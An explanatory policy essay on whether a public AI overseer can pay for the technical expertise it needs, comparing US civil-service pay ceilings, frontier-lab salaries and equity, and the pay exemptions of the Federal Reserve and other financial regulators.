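# Can a public AI overseer pay for the expertise it needs? Pay-scale exemptions, secondments and frontier-lab salaries

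## Why does an overseer's pay matter, and how are public salaries normally set?

An overseer of frontier AI is a public body that tests, inspects or supervises the companies building the most capable AI systems, whether or not it has legal powers over them. These companies are called frontier labs, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Two examples of overseers are Britain's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States. Both need people who understand how the newest systems work, and many of those people work at a frontier lab or could.

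Frontier AI labs pay much more than governments do. Central banks have faced a milder version of this problem for decades, and some, including the US Federal Reserve, have a pay-scale exemption, which is a legal power to set salaries outside the civil-service scale. An AI overseer could have one too, and it could also borrow staff from the labs on secondment, a fixed-term loan after which the employee normally goes back. Whether the two together would be enough depends on what the overseer needs the expertise for and which pay rules the exemption would cover.

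### What the experts are for

An overseer runs its own tests on a model, for example to find out whether the model can help a novice break into a computer network. It also reads the evidence a developer offers that its model is safe. If it has the power to, it can inspect a lab's records and security. It either advises ministers on restrictions or orders them itself.

People can want all this without wanting strict regulation. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a March 2026 brief for the America First Policy Institute, Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood argue for removing rules on AI companies. But they also think that only the federal government can comprehensively assess AI systems for abilities that bear on national security, evaluate foreign models and coordinate classified threat assessments, and that it lacks the staff to do so.

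Each of these tasks is difficult because the firm knows more than its supervisor. A lab chooses the training data, watches the model change during training, runs many internal tests and decides which of them to write up. Economists call this an information asymmetry, and supervisors of banks and aircraft makers face it too.

Suppose a lab reports that its new model solved 5 of 100 tasks in a hacking test. The model may be bad at hacking, or the testers may have given it only one attempt at each task, withheld tools, or used a version that tends to refuse such requests. Drawing out the most a model can do is a specialist skill called elicitation. Someone who has done it will ask how many attempts the model had and will want to rerun the test with a better set-up. A reviewer without that experience may well record "5%" without asking, and could then underestimate the model even if the lab reported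 its result honestly.

Hiring experts is one of the few ways to narrow the gap directly. A law can force a lab to disclose more, but someone has to be able to understand the disclosures. Penalties for false statements deter lies, but do much less about a weak test that nobody recognised as weak. An outside auditor can help, but someone in government then has to judge the auditor. Even experts won't learn much without access to the model or the lab's records, and pay is only one of the things that decide whether they take the job. Salvador and colleagues also point to slow hiring and the low prestige of government work.

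### Grades, steps and the ceiling

Most white-collar employees of the US federal government are on a single pay scale, the General Schedule. It dates from 1949 and covered about 1.5 million people in September 2021, according to Schwemle (2022), in *Federal Pay*, a Congressional Research Service report. The scale has 15 grades, from GS-1 to GS-15, with ten steps in each. Officials assign each job a grade based on the kind of work, its difficulty and responsibility, and the qualifications it requires. The grade sets the salary range for whoever holds the job, and employees move up the steps mostly through length of service.

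General Schedule base pay in 2026 runs from $22,584 to $164,301, according to *Salary Table 2026-GS* (2026) from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency. Employees also receive a locality payment, a percentage of base pay that depends on where the job is. Within one area, the percentage is the same for every General Schedule job, whether the employee is an archivist or a machine-learning engineer.

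By law, a General Schedule employee's base and locality pay together cannot exceed level IV of the Executive Schedule, a separate five-level scale for senior appointees. OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026) puts level IV at $197,200 and level I, the top rate, at $253,100, up from $195,200 and $250,600 in 2025. Level I caps the total a General Schedule employee can receive in a year, including bonuses and awards. Senior specialists and scientists are in a separate category, and their basic pay can go somewhat higher, as OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-SL/ST* (2026) sets out.

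| Normal US federal ceiling | 2026 rate |
|---|---|
| General Schedule, base plus locality pay (Executive Schedule level IV) | $197,200 |
| Senior-level and scientific posts, agency without a certified appraisal system | $209,600 |
| Senior-level and scientific posts, agency with a certified appraisal system | $228,000 |
| General Schedule, total pay with bonuses and awards (Executive Schedule level I) | $253,100 |

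In expensive cities the ceiling produces pay compression, where several steps or even grades have the same salary. In San Francisco, where an AI overseer might well want an office, the locality payment is 46.34%. It would raise the base pay of an employee at GS-15, step 10 from $164,301 to about $240,400, but the ceiling limits the salary to $197,200. OPM's *Salary Table 2026-SF* (2026) lists that same salary for the last two steps of GS-14 and the last eight of GS-15, which is ten of the twenty rates in the top two grades. Schwemle counted eight in 2022. In the Washington area, the last five steps of GS-15 are at the ceiling (OPM, 2026). A team leader at the ceiling who takes on a harder job within the scale gets no raise.

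Pay compression persists because General Schedule staff can get rises in both base pay and locality pay, while the Executive Schedule has no locality payment. Its rates may rise no faster than General Schedule base pay, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative, Executive, and Judicial Officials* explains, so more people hit the cap in any year with a locality rise. Politics has also held the cap down. An old report, *Federal Executive Pay Compression Worsens*, blamed the link between executive salaries and those of members of Congress, who are reluctant to vote themselves a rise.

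The ceiling is unlikely to rise soon. In August 2026 President Trump told Congress that base and locality pay for most civilian staff would stay at 2026 rates in 2027, according to Federal News Network's *Trump officially plans for civilian federal pay freeze in 2027* (2026). The freeze becomes final only when he signs an executive order, usually in December. If he does, level IV should stay at $197,200 for another year because the scales are linked.

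Britain has no single table of this kind. Each department sets pay for grades below the senior civil service, within limits that the centre of government publishes each year. The senior grades share common pay bands, and the highest salaries need a Treasury minister's approval. A department that wants to pay an engineer more than its own top official therefore needs this approval, and has to justify the salary publicly if the press reports it.

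### Why governments keep uniform scales

The pay scale has real arguments behind it. One is fairness. The Federal Employees Pay Comparability Act of 1990, which governs how General Schedule pay is set, lists equal pay for substantially equal work within each local area as its first principle. Another is that a common scale limits competition between agencies for staff. If one agency can pay twice what another pays for the same work, some of its recruits will come from the other agency. An AI overseer with an exemption might fill its posts partly with staff from the defence department or the cyber-security agency, and the government as a whole would then gain fewer experts than the overseer hired.

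Presidents cite cost when they limit federal pay rises. The 1990 Act contains a formula meant to bring federal pay close to private pay, and the president has to issue an alternative plan each year to stop it from taking effect. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Freezes 2027 Civilian Federal Pay, Carves Out Law Enforcement Increase* (2026), Trump said in his August letter that without such a plan locality pay would rise by an average of 20.6% in January 2027, at a cost of $26 billion in the first year. That sum covers the whole civilian workforce. If an overseer had 200 technical staff, each paid $200,000 above the present ceiling, the extra cost would be $40 million a year, or less than 0.2% of the $26 billion. I would not expect the direct cost to decide the matter for a body of that size. The more serious worry is that other agencies will then ask for the same treatment.

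Nobody seems to know how large that wider bill would be. In GovExec's *Pay compression* (2023), an expert on federal pay described asking the White House budget office how much labour costs would rise, and how much the government would save on recruitment, if the top rate went from nearly $200,000 to $300,000 or $400,000. He had found no good answer, because the government lacked the capacity to run such scenarios accurately.

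The third argument for fixed pay rates is that they make patronage harder. A manager who can choose both whom to hire and what to pay them can reward a friend or a party loyalist. Salvador and colleagues, who want much looser hiring rules, accept that the current ones were introduced to prevent favouritism. This matters especially for an AI overseer, because a lab that loses a ruling will look for signs that the officials behind it got their jobs through connections.

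Even so, the scale fails by the standards of its own statute. The 1990 Act also calls for pay distinctions that match distinctions in work, but pay compression removes those distinctions at the top of the scale. The Act calls for pay comparable with non-federal pay too, yet the government has not followed the locality formula since January 1994. Schwemle quotes the three senior officials who advise the president on pay as saying that the method of setting one rate per area "has lacked credibility" from the start. A single percentage averages over many occupations, so it can be about right for an area as a whole and still be wrong by a multiple for AI researchers.

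One answer is to raise everybody's pay. The union AFGE argues for this in its *2026 federal pay issue paper* (2026), saying that closing the gap with private employers protects the integrity of the civil service. Whatever its merits for the wider workforce, a general raise would do little for an AI overseer. Even the 20.6% locality rise that Trump stopped would have lifted the salary of someone already at the cap only as far as the cap itself rose. The case for uniform pay looks strongest where thousands of public employees do similar work, and weakest for a few hundred specialists with hardly any counterparts elsewhere in government.

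### Four freedoms that often travel together

People who say that an AI overseer should be "like a central bank" may mean that it should have a higher salary ceiling, faster hiring, independence from ministers, or its own source of funding. Central banks often have several of these at once, which makes it hard to tell which of them helps the banks hire experts. Other public bodies have one without the others.

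In 2008 Congress raised the pay cap for staff of the Government Accountability Office, its audit body, by one level of the Executive Schedule, to what was then $158,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Executive Schedule IV Pay Cap on General Schedule Compensation*. The office still depended on Congress for its budget. OPM made a much larger exception in August 2026, when it issued a final rule on pay for up to 400 national security posts, as *400 federal positions will now earn salaries of $400,000* (Sandiford, 2026) reports. The government can therefore lift the ceiling when it wants to, without creating a new independent agency.

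Direct-hire authority under US law lets an agency skip most of the usual ranking and selection procedure, which speeds up hiring but leaves candidates with an offer from the same pay table. OPM has allowed this for technical AI roles through 2028. Salvador and colleagues concede that the authority makes it easier to select candidates, and that attracting suitable ones is the greater challenge.

An agency can be independent without paying more. Congress set up the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as an independent body to license and inspect reactors, yet its general pay scale for Dallas stops at the usual $197,200, according to NRC's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW* (2026). Independence can also shrink while the pay scale stays the same. A rule that OPM completed in February 2026 makes about 50,000 career staff in policy-related roles easier to dismiss, by the estimate in FedScoop's *Roughly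 50,000 could lose federal workforce protections under new OPM rule*. OPM says the rule forbids political discrimination, while critics expect loyalists to replace experts. The difference between independence and pay matters for an overseer because a very well-paid expert is of limited use if a minister can bury the findings or dismiss the person who wrote them.

The nuclear regulator also recovers most of its costs through fees on the companies it licenses, so an industry levy does not automatically raise an agency's pay ceiling. Nor can an agency with permission to pay $400,000 do so if its budget has no room for it. The US Tech Force, a federal scheme that places technologists in agencies for one or two years, leaves the agencies to fund the salaries. Salvador and colleagues want Congress to provide $50 million so that OPM can cover a third of the cost.

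A pay-scale exemption gives an overseer the first of these freedoms but doesn't guarantee the others. Its value depends on whether the overseer can use it to attract the people it wants and keep them when a lab makes an offer. That in turn depends on whether it needs researchers who could build a frontier model themselves or people who can test one and judge what its developer claims about it, because the two groups may command very different salaries.

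## How large is the pay gap between government and the frontier labs?

A typical technical employee at a frontier lab earns a base salary about one and a half times the General Schedule maximum of $197,200. With shares included, the average employee of OpenAI or Anthropic costs the company well over $1 million a year, more than six times that maximum. The labs do not publish full pay scales, so outsiders have worked out these figures from visa paperwork, accounts that OpenAI showed its investors and, since October 2026, the prospectus that Anthropic filed before it listed on the stock market.

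### Base salaries

A US employer that wants an H-1B visa for a skilled foreign worker has to tell the Department of Labor what it will pay. These public records are the best source on lab salaries for particular jobs, but they leave out bonuses and shares and cover only foreign recruits. The news site Dagens collected OpenAI's figures from filings for 2025, and Ellis' *Anthropic, PBC H1B Salaries* (2026) does the same for Anthropic.

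| Job in the 2025 visa filings | Base salary | Multiple of the $197,200 ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI research scientist | $245,000 to $685,000 | 1.2 to 3.5 |
| OpenAI research engineer | $210,000 to $460,000 | 1.1 to 2.3 |
| OpenAI intelligence and investigations staff | $320,000 to $382,500 | 1.6 to 1.9 |
| OpenAI security engineer | $310,000 to $325,000 | 1.6 |
| Anthropic member of technical staff | median $315,000 | 1.6 |

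The highest salaries have risen quickly. In July 2025, *What top US tech firms pay their employees* (Nguyen, 2025) gave maximums of $530,000 at OpenAI and $690,000 at Anthropic. By June 2026, Business Insider had found two Anthropic posts with base salaries of $1.12 million and $1.38 million. Both have the title "member of technical staff". Shopifreaks' *Anthropic is quietly minting millionaires* (2026) points out that this title is so broad that the holders could be leading researchers or experienced executives. Anthropic had certified roughly 80 visa posts in half a year, so these two are a poor guide to what it pays most people.

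The medians may be too low because employers can enter a salary range on the form, and databases then tend to list the bottom of it. H1B Salary Data's *Research Engineer at Anthropic, PBC $215,000* records one such filing, with a range of $215,000 to $500,000. Ellis also gives $215,000 as the median for Anthropic's research engineers. If many of the filings are like this one, that median is closer to a starting offer than to what a research engineer there typically earns.

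A government could pay salaries of this size if it chose to. OPM now permits $400,000 for some national security posts, which is more than the median salary for Anthropic's technical staff and more than any salary in OpenAI's filings for security engineers and investigators. Most of the pay gap comes from compensation other than salary.

### Shares

OpenAI's stock compensation averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across a workforce of roughly 4,000, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2026). The average excludes salary and cash bonuses. Some researchers and engineers received cash bonuses of several million dollars in 2025, according to CTech, which also cites the Journal. The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* reports that stock compensation equaled 46.2% of OpenAI's revenue, compared with an average of about 6%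 at 18 other technology firms.

Anthropic's figures are better documented because a company that sells shares to the public has to disclose its costs. It spent $1.711 billion on personnel between July and September 2026 and had about 5,300 employees at the end of that period. In *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, Kabir (2026) calculates that this is $106,920 per employee per month, or about $1.3 million a year. About $1.1 billion of the quarter's total was stock. The rest was equivalent to roughly $460,000 a year per employee, and Teknofilo's *Anthropic gasta más de 95.000 € al mes por empleado* explains that this includes bonuses, benefits and the employer's social contributions as well as salaries. The $460,000 figure is an average across all employees, including sales and support staff.

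The $1.3 million is probably an underestimate. Most of Anthropic's recent awards are restricted stock units, which are shares promised to employees who stay for a set time. Until the company listed, accounting rules kept their cost out of its expenses, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* explains. Anthropic expected to book $8.2 billion for them on the day of the listing and another $24.1 billion over about two years, according to *Anthropic déclare des dépenses de personnel de 1,7 milliard de dollars*. The total is about $6 million per current employee.

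These charges reflect an award's value when the company makes it, which can be very different from what the employee ends up with. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 in the initial public offering, and they closed at $97.17 on the first day of trading, 19 November 2026 (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*). *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*, a New York Times analysis by Weinberg, estimates that an employee who received options on $1 million of stock in 2024 would have about $66 million on average after staying long enough for the options to vest.

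NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* reaches the often-repeated figure of $44 million per employee by valuing all outstanding options and stock units at $83 each and dividing the total by 5,300 employees. This ignores the price employees must pay to exercise their options, though subtracting it would take only about $5 billion off the $232.5 billion total. The larger problem is that early staff hold most of the wealth. Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, estimates that about 600 employees have more than $100 million each and that 2,800 have more than $10 million. Sacra estimates that only about 2,800 current and former employees have more than $1 million, but it counted only vested shares and assumed a lower company value, which explains at least some of the difference. Both firms relied on models because the prospectus does not list what each person holds, as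 International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* notes.

The industry's most famous offers are even less useful as a guide to what an overseer would have to pay. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of up to $100 million, and Kabir mentions a Meta recruit with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion. That recruit left after a year. Companies make such offers to a few people they expect to change the course of a research programme, and no public body is likely to be bidding for them.

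### Why a salary cannot replace equity

Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, had a salary of $706,250 in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A central bank with freedom over pay might just be able to match that. But when Rao joined in 2024 he also received options on 14 million shares at $1.30 each, which Reuters estimates are now worth roughly $1 billion before tax. Equity also widens the gap for much more junior jobs. In May 2024 Anthropic advertised an administrative job at $140,000 to $190,000 plus equity, and a federal agency could have matched the salary but not the equity.

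Equity also makes leaving expensive. Suppose a researcher receives $2 million of shares that vest in equal yearly parts over four years, and the share price triples in her first two years. She then owns half of the shares, but must stay two more years to receive the other half, now worth $3 million. To compensate her, a public employer would have to pay her $1.5 million a year for those two years on top of her lab salary, even if the share price rose no further. Andrew Benson, who runs Hill, told CNN that very few staff had left Anthropic because they knew what leaving would cost them, according to Antena 3's *Aproape toți angajații Anthropic sunt acum milionari*. His firm has an interest in the story, but the calculation above supports his explanation.

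A public body has no shares to offer, and it could hardly pay inspectors in shares of the companies they inspect. It could promise a cash bonus to people who stay for four years, which would copy the vesting period but not the chance of a sixty-fold gain.

New recruits to a lab no longer have much of that chance either. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at the offering price. If it grew 66-fold from there, it would be worth about $100 trillion, close to the yearly output of the world economy. Shares can also fall, and Anthropic's lost 13% between the opening trade and the close on their first day. So someone choosing between a lab and an overseer in 2027 should compare the government salary with the lab's salary plus the present value of the shares on offer, minus a discount for risk. The gap is still large, but much smaller than the fortunes of people who joined in 2023 would suggest.

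### The people an overseer would want

The averages at OpenAI and Anthropic cover everyone from the people who design training runs to customer support staff. An overseer would mostly hire evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, along with security specialists and safety researchers.

In visa filings, salaries for OpenAI's security engineers range from $310,000 to $325,000, less than half the top salary for its research scientists. Its investigations staff earn up to $382,500. Safety researchers' salaries are harder to identify because a filing for a "member of technical staff" does not show whether the person tests models or trains them. The filings also don't show how much stock goes with each job. An evaluator may not get the $1.5 million average, but her pay isn't necessarily a small part of it either, since any employee who joined early enough has done well.

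Non-profit evaluators may be a better benchmark than the labs. METR, for instance, is an independent group that measures what frontier models can do, and it has no valuable shares to give its staff. If it can hire good people for a salary alone, an overseer that pays the same should be able to as well. The relevant gap would then be between METR's salaries and the civil-service ceiling.

### What it would cost to match the labs

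An illustrative calculation shows the total pay for a team of 100 technical staff at different salary levels. It excludes pensions, offices and the computing power the team would need for tests.

| Pay per person | What the figure corresponds to | Yearly bill for 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| $195,000 | Just under the General Schedule ceiling | $19.5 million |
| $400,000 | OPM's exception for national security posts | $40 million |
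| $460,000 | Anthropic's average cost per employee without stock | $46 million |
| $1.5 million | OpenAI's average stock compensation in 2025 | $150 million |

The last of these pay bills is fifteen times the $10 million a year allotted to CAISI, the US testing centre, and even the first is nearly double it. CAISI could not afford 100 people at the pay ceiling, so the ceiling is hardly its main difficulty.

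But $150 million is modest for a regulator that charges its industry. The US audit regulator, which is funded by fees from listed companies and broker-dealers, has a personnel budget of $272.9 million. Anthropic spends about $150 million on its own staff every eight days. It had $33.24 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so paying the whole of a $150 million levy would have cost it less than half of one percent of that.

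The obstacles to matching lab pay for a small staff are therefore largely legal and political. Congress would have to permit salaries almost six times the top Executive Schedule rate and defend them to voters. The labs might also lobby against the levy, although it would cost them very little relative to their budgets.

An overseer that paid the labs' average would still lose the people whom a lab values far above the average, and the labs could raise their offers faster than a public body can. It is also not obvious that the overseer should pay that much. At $400,000 to $460,000, it would come close to the cash part of lab pay for the jobs it most needs to fill, at a third of the cost of matching the average. It would have to rely on something other than money to make up for the missing shares.

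### What might make up the difference

Some people would take a pay cut to work on AI safety in government, but no one knows how many. According to Weinberg, many of Anthropic's early employees have grown alarmed about what advanced AI could do, and some signed a petition in July 2026 urging the US government to lead an effort to "pace" its development. They seem like natural recruits for an overseer, but signing a petition takes little commitment, and people who believe in the cause may think they serve it best where they are. Anthropic encourages that belief. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose, in this case the responsible development of AI, against its shareholders' interests.

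There are signs that Anthropic's sense of mission is weakening as the company grows. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* cites one unnamed source who said that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries about recruits who come for the money. Anthropic's interviewers reportedly ask candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI research for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. One candidate admitted that he would not be happy. These are two anecdotes about one company, and nobody seems to have surveyed lab staff on how large a pay cut they would accept for public work.

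The influence an overseer can offer is a more mixed attraction. Researchers told Axios that they care about computing power, having a say in what gets built and freedom to choose their technical approach. A lab can usually offer more of the first two. An overseer can offer a view across several labs' models and, if it has legal powers, a part in deciding whether a system is safe enough to release. That might well appeal to a researcher who feels that colleagues ignore her warnings, but the evidence is again what people tell journalists. Where researchers actually go is better evidence, and every destination Axios names is another AI company. Some researchers also think this is the worst time to accept a low salary, because they expect their skills to command a premium for only a few more years, until AI does more of the research itself.

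The most promising recruits may be those who have already made their money. In April 2026, before the public offering, Anthropic arranged for current and former employees and some other shareholders to sell about $4.66 billion of stock, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. By the end of September, employees and other option holders had about $73 billion in gains on options they could already exercise. Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading. Someone with $10 million in shares could therefore sell $1 million worth before tax, about five years' pay at the General Schedule ceiling. If Hill is right that 2,800 employees hold that much, and 1% of them wanted to work for an overseer, the overseer would have 28 experienced recruits for whom salary hardly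 matters. They would probably have to give up their remaining shares, though, which could cost them far more than the salary.

No one knows whether even one in a hundred would come. Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the question of departures on the morning of the listing, but it will take months to answer. Rich employees can retire, start companies or join a rival. They can also act on their worries by giving money away. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* reports that staff hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares to charity, and that Anthropic will add three shares for each one pledged.

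Anthropic staff may sell up to another 35% of their holdings once the company publishes its 2026 results. An overseer that hopes to recruit some of them would benefit from having its posts approved and open by then.

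## How do central banks and bank regulators pay outside civil-service scales?

The US Federal Reserve can create staff posts and set their pay without outside approval. It has set its own staff salaries since 1913, and Congress has gradually given most other US financial regulators similar freedom. In March 2026 the Fed advertised for a division director at up to $345,900 a year, about $149,000 above the General Schedule ceiling. An AI overseer with the Fed's pay scale could offer far more than the civil service does, but it would still pay less than the labs' base salaries for many technical jobs and would have to recruit in a much harder market.

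### The law behind the Federal Reserve's exemption

The Federal Reserve System has a Board of Governors, a federal agency in Washington, and twelve regional Reserve Banks, which do much of the daily work of supervising banks and running payment systems. Two provisions in section 10 of the Federal Reserve Act give the Board control over its staff's pay.

Twice a year, the Federal Reserve Board charges the Reserve Banks enough to cover its expected expenses and salaries for the next six months, plus any deficit from the last six. Each bank's share depends on its capital and surplus. Under the Federal Reserve Act, this money does not count as government funds, so Congress does not vote on the Board's budget. The public still pays indirectly, because the Reserve Banks normally hand their remaining earnings to the Treasury.

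Under the other provision, the employment and pay of the Board's staff "shall be governed solely" by the Act, specific amendments to it and the Board's own rules. The Board can therefore set its own grades, bonuses and benefits without following the General Schedule.

OPM challenged this after Congress passed the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978, which created the Senior Executive Service, a government-wide corps of senior managers under common rules. OPM claimed that the Board's senior staff belonged in it. The Board disagreed, and OPM asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) for a ruling.

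OPM reasonably argued that the Board's employees had been civil servants of a special kind since 1941, so the 1978 Act covered them. The original Act of 1913 exempted the Board's staff from civil-service law but left the president free to bring them under it. In April 1941 President Roosevelt extended the civil-service rules to every federal executive post without a specific exemption. That December he put the Board's posts on a list of jobs that could be filled without an examination. OPM reasoned that the posts would have needed this exception only if the rules otherwise applied to them.

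GAO's *Applicability of Senior Executive Service to Federal Reserve Board* (1979), also known as decision B-195418, sided with the Board, partly because of an exchange of letters between President Roosevelt and the Civil Service Commission. In December 1940 the Board's chairman sent Roosevelt a draft letter informing the Commission that the president did not intend to place the Board's staff under civil-service rules or the federal pay classification. According to a memo in the Board's files, the White House retyped the letter and Roosevelt signed it. The Commission replied that it would act accordingly. GAO concluded that Roosevelt could hardly have meant his 1941 orders to do the opposite.

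GAO also relied on the general rule that a narrow law still applies when a later, broader law overlaps with it, unless the legislature clearly meant to replace the narrow one. Congress had dealt with the Board's staff specifically in 1913 and 1933, and GAO found nothing in the history of the 1978 Act to suggest that Congress wanted to change the arrangement.

The 1913 wording let the president withdraw the exemption, and OPM built its case on that clause. The "governed solely" wording, which Congress added in 1933, was much harder to get around. The source of the Board's money also helped, since Roosevelt cited it in his letter as one of two reasons for leaving the staff alone. An AI overseer could have the same pay clause, but if it depended on yearly appropriations, it would lack that second protection. Neither protection would stop Congress from repealing the exemption.

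### What the Board pays its staff and its governors

Most of the Federal Reserve Board's professional staff are on numbered FR grades, and division directors have their own grade. Job advertisements are the best current source on pay. Ombuds Blog (2026) reproduced one for a post in the office that handles complaints about the Fed, and a Federal Reserve (2026) notice sought a benefits analyst. The higher salaries come from the Federal Reserve's *Sr. Financial Institution Policy Analyst* (2026) and *Director, Reserve Bank Operations and Payment Systems* (2026).

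| Post advertised in 2026 | Grade | Salary range | Top of range against the $197,200 ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ombuds post | FR-26 | $111,400 to $176,900 | 10% below |
| Senior benefits analyst | FR-26 to FR-27 | $128,600 to $190,900 | 3% below |
| Senior analyst, bank supervision | FR-27 to FR-28 | $140,500 to $250,400 | 27% above |
| Division director | D0 | $303,600 to $345,900 | 75% above |

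The senior analyst role is the most relevant of these to an AI overseer. The job, as advertised, calls for six years' experience. The analyst designs and carries out analyses and may lead a project.

The maximum salary for the Board's grade FR-28 was about 15% above the General Schedule ceiling in 2012 and is now 27% above it. The Federal Reserve's *2012 FR Salary Structures* lists the FR-28 maximum as $178,130, compared with a General Schedule ceiling of $155,500 that year.

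Bonuses come on top of these salaries, but outsiders cannot see how much any one person receives. When someone asked for every employee's pay in 2021, the Federal Reserve (2021) agreed to name only staff with base salaries of $225,000 or more. It withheld individual bonuses because they depend on merit and would reveal how managers had rated people. An overseer with a similar exemption should expect such requests, and a lab that wanted to hire the overseer's best people could also read the published list.

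The governors, by contrast, are paid on the Executive Schedule, with the chair at level I and the others at level II. Level I is officially $253,100, but the Federal Reserve's website, updated in May 2026, lists the chair's salary as $203,500 and the other governors' as $183,100. The difference is probably due to a pay freeze that Congress has kept in place for certain senior political appointees while the official rates have risen. A division director can therefore earn 70% more than the chair, and the other governors earn less than a General Schedule employee at the pay ceiling.

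Federal Reserve staff have long been able to earn more than the chair. Fortune's *At least 113 staffers at U.S. Fed earn more than Janet Yellen* (2014) reported that the Board's 113 best-paid employees had an average salary of $246,506, while then-chair Yellen earned $201,700. The General Schedule's ceiling largely prevents staff elsewhere in government from out-earning the head of their agency. Congress exempted the Fed from that ceiling and has kept the exemption despite the publicity. The job of Fed chair has enough prestige to attract candidates at almost any salary, and some of them are already rich. The head of an AI overseer might also accept a modest salary, but its engineers probably would not, so an exemption would have to set their pay independently of the director's.

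### Restraint without a legal duty

The Fed's leaders do not use all the freedom the law gives them over pay. When Congress froze federal civilian pay for 2011, the Reserve Banks had been planning rises averaging 2.8%. In *2011 Reserve Bank Budgets*, Yellen, Wilken and colleagues (2011) recommended 2.0% for ordinary employees and nothing for officers, senior professionals or the banks' presidents, unless they were promoted. They wrote that this would comply with the "spirit" of the freeze and that the Board had treated its own staff the same way. Their guidelines also ruled out workarounds such as promotions in name only and widespread retention payments. The plan cost about $21 million less than the one they had meant to recommend.

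The senior people who got nothing were already well paid. They are also the nearest equivalent of the specialists an AI overseer would least want to lose. The Federal Reserve's figures for 2010 show that the president of the New York Reserve Bank earned $410,780 and its 406 other officers about $232,600 on average. The Board's own scale moved slowly in the same period. Both ends of grade FR-28 rose by nearly 5% between the Federal Reserve's *2008 FR Salary Structures* (2008) and its *2009 FR Salary Structures* (2009), but over the next three years the minimum did not change and the maximum rose by 2.5%.

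The Federal Reserve Board's 2027 budget limits pay rises at the Reserve Banks to 1%, down from 3% to 4% in earlier years, according to the Turkish newspaper Sözcü's account of a Bloomberg report (*Dünya devi 2027 için kararını verdi*). Inflation is expected to reach 3.7% by the end of 2026, so most staff will be worse off. Managers told them that the decision was unrelated to their performance. At the time, the Trump administration was planning its pay freeze for federal civilian employees, and unions were asking for a 3.8% rise instead, according to Wagner (2026), *Unions call for 3.8% pay raise as part of funding deal*. The Fed says it aims to reduce costs, and no published evidence shows that it was copying the federal freeze, but its staff will be treated much the same as federal civilian employees.

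Jobs at the Fed have been less secure than salaries. In May 2025, while the Trump administration was cutting staff across the government, Jerome Powell, then the chair, announced plans to shrink the Fed's workforce by about 10%. He offered deferred resignation to employees who were eligible for retirement, according to Axios' *Federal Reserve to reduce staff by 10%* (2025). Fox Business' *Federal Reserve to cut its workforce by 10% in coming years* reported that a hiring freeze was already in place. In *A message from Chair Jerome Powell* (2025), Powell defended the Board's record, saying that its staff had grown by only about 1% a year over the previous decade. A letter released by the Senate Banking Committee cites an October 2025 Wall Street Journal report that the Fed would also cut its bank supervision staff by 30%.

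The Fed's critics want it to have a smaller staff. *New Fed Chair Has Chance to Right-Size ‘Disaster’ of Bloated Staff*, an opinion piece in the Washington Free Beacon, bases its case largely on a comparison of the Federal Reserve's 24,179 staff with about 5,000 at the European Central Bank. The comparison is misleading because the euro area's national central banks do much of the work there, and Germany's alone has a core staff of 10,333. But the argument has powerful supporters, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has called the Reserve Banks a "management disaster". Fed governor Christopher Waller's proposal to streamline the Fed's operations has also raised fears for the regional banks' autonomy, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Waller’s push to shake up Fed stirs fears over regional autonomy* (2026).

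An AI overseer would have a few hundred staff and none of the Fed's history, so it would probably find such pressure harder to resist. A pay-scale exemption would let it pay well in its first year, but whether it could keep doing so during a federal pay freeze would depend on how willing its leaders were to be unpopular.

### How other regulators got the same freedom

For most of the twentieth century, the Fed was an exception among bank regulators because its pay was outside the General Schedule. In the 1980s hundreds of savings-and-loan associations, which took deposits and lent mainly for home purchases, became insolvent at great public expense. Congress responded in 1989 with the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act (FIRREA), which freed several bank regulators from the General Schedule. Section 1206 requires the agencies it lists to tell one another and Congress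 what they pay, and to "seek to maintain comparability" in salaries and benefits. The Federal Reserve Board is not on the list, although the listed agencies look at what it pays.

The law's comparability duty concerns pay at other regulators, not pay in the industry. Suppose one agency pays its examiners $150,000, another pays $140,000, and banks pay $250,000 for the same skills. The second agency can meet its duty with a $10,000 raise, which would leave both agencies $100,000 behind the banks. The law was meant to help the agencies recruit and to stop them from outbidding one another for the same people.

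Pay outside the civil-service scales was generous by government standards. American Banker's *FHFB* (2004) lists a salary of $270,882 for the executive director of the National Credit Union Administration, which supervises small lenders owned by their members. At least six Reserve Bank presidents on the same list earned less, including those of Boston and Dallas.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stock markets, stayed on the General Schedule until 2002 and lost people to law firms, banks and better-paid regulators. GAO reviewed its staffing in 2001 and 2002 and found about a third of the staff had left between 1998 and 2000. Turnover among its attorneys, accountants and examiners was 15% in 2000, more than twice the rate for comparable jobs across the government. In January 2002 Congress let the SEC set its own pay and told it to seek pay comparable to that of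 the bank regulators.

GAO also found that turnover had fallen to 9% in 2001, before the new law raised pay. The dot-com boom had ended, and outside jobs were scarcer. Turnover at a specialist agency may depend at least as much on the state of the industry as on the agency's own pay scale. AI labs are still expanding quickly, so an overseer set up now would hire in conditions closer to those of 2000 than of 2001.

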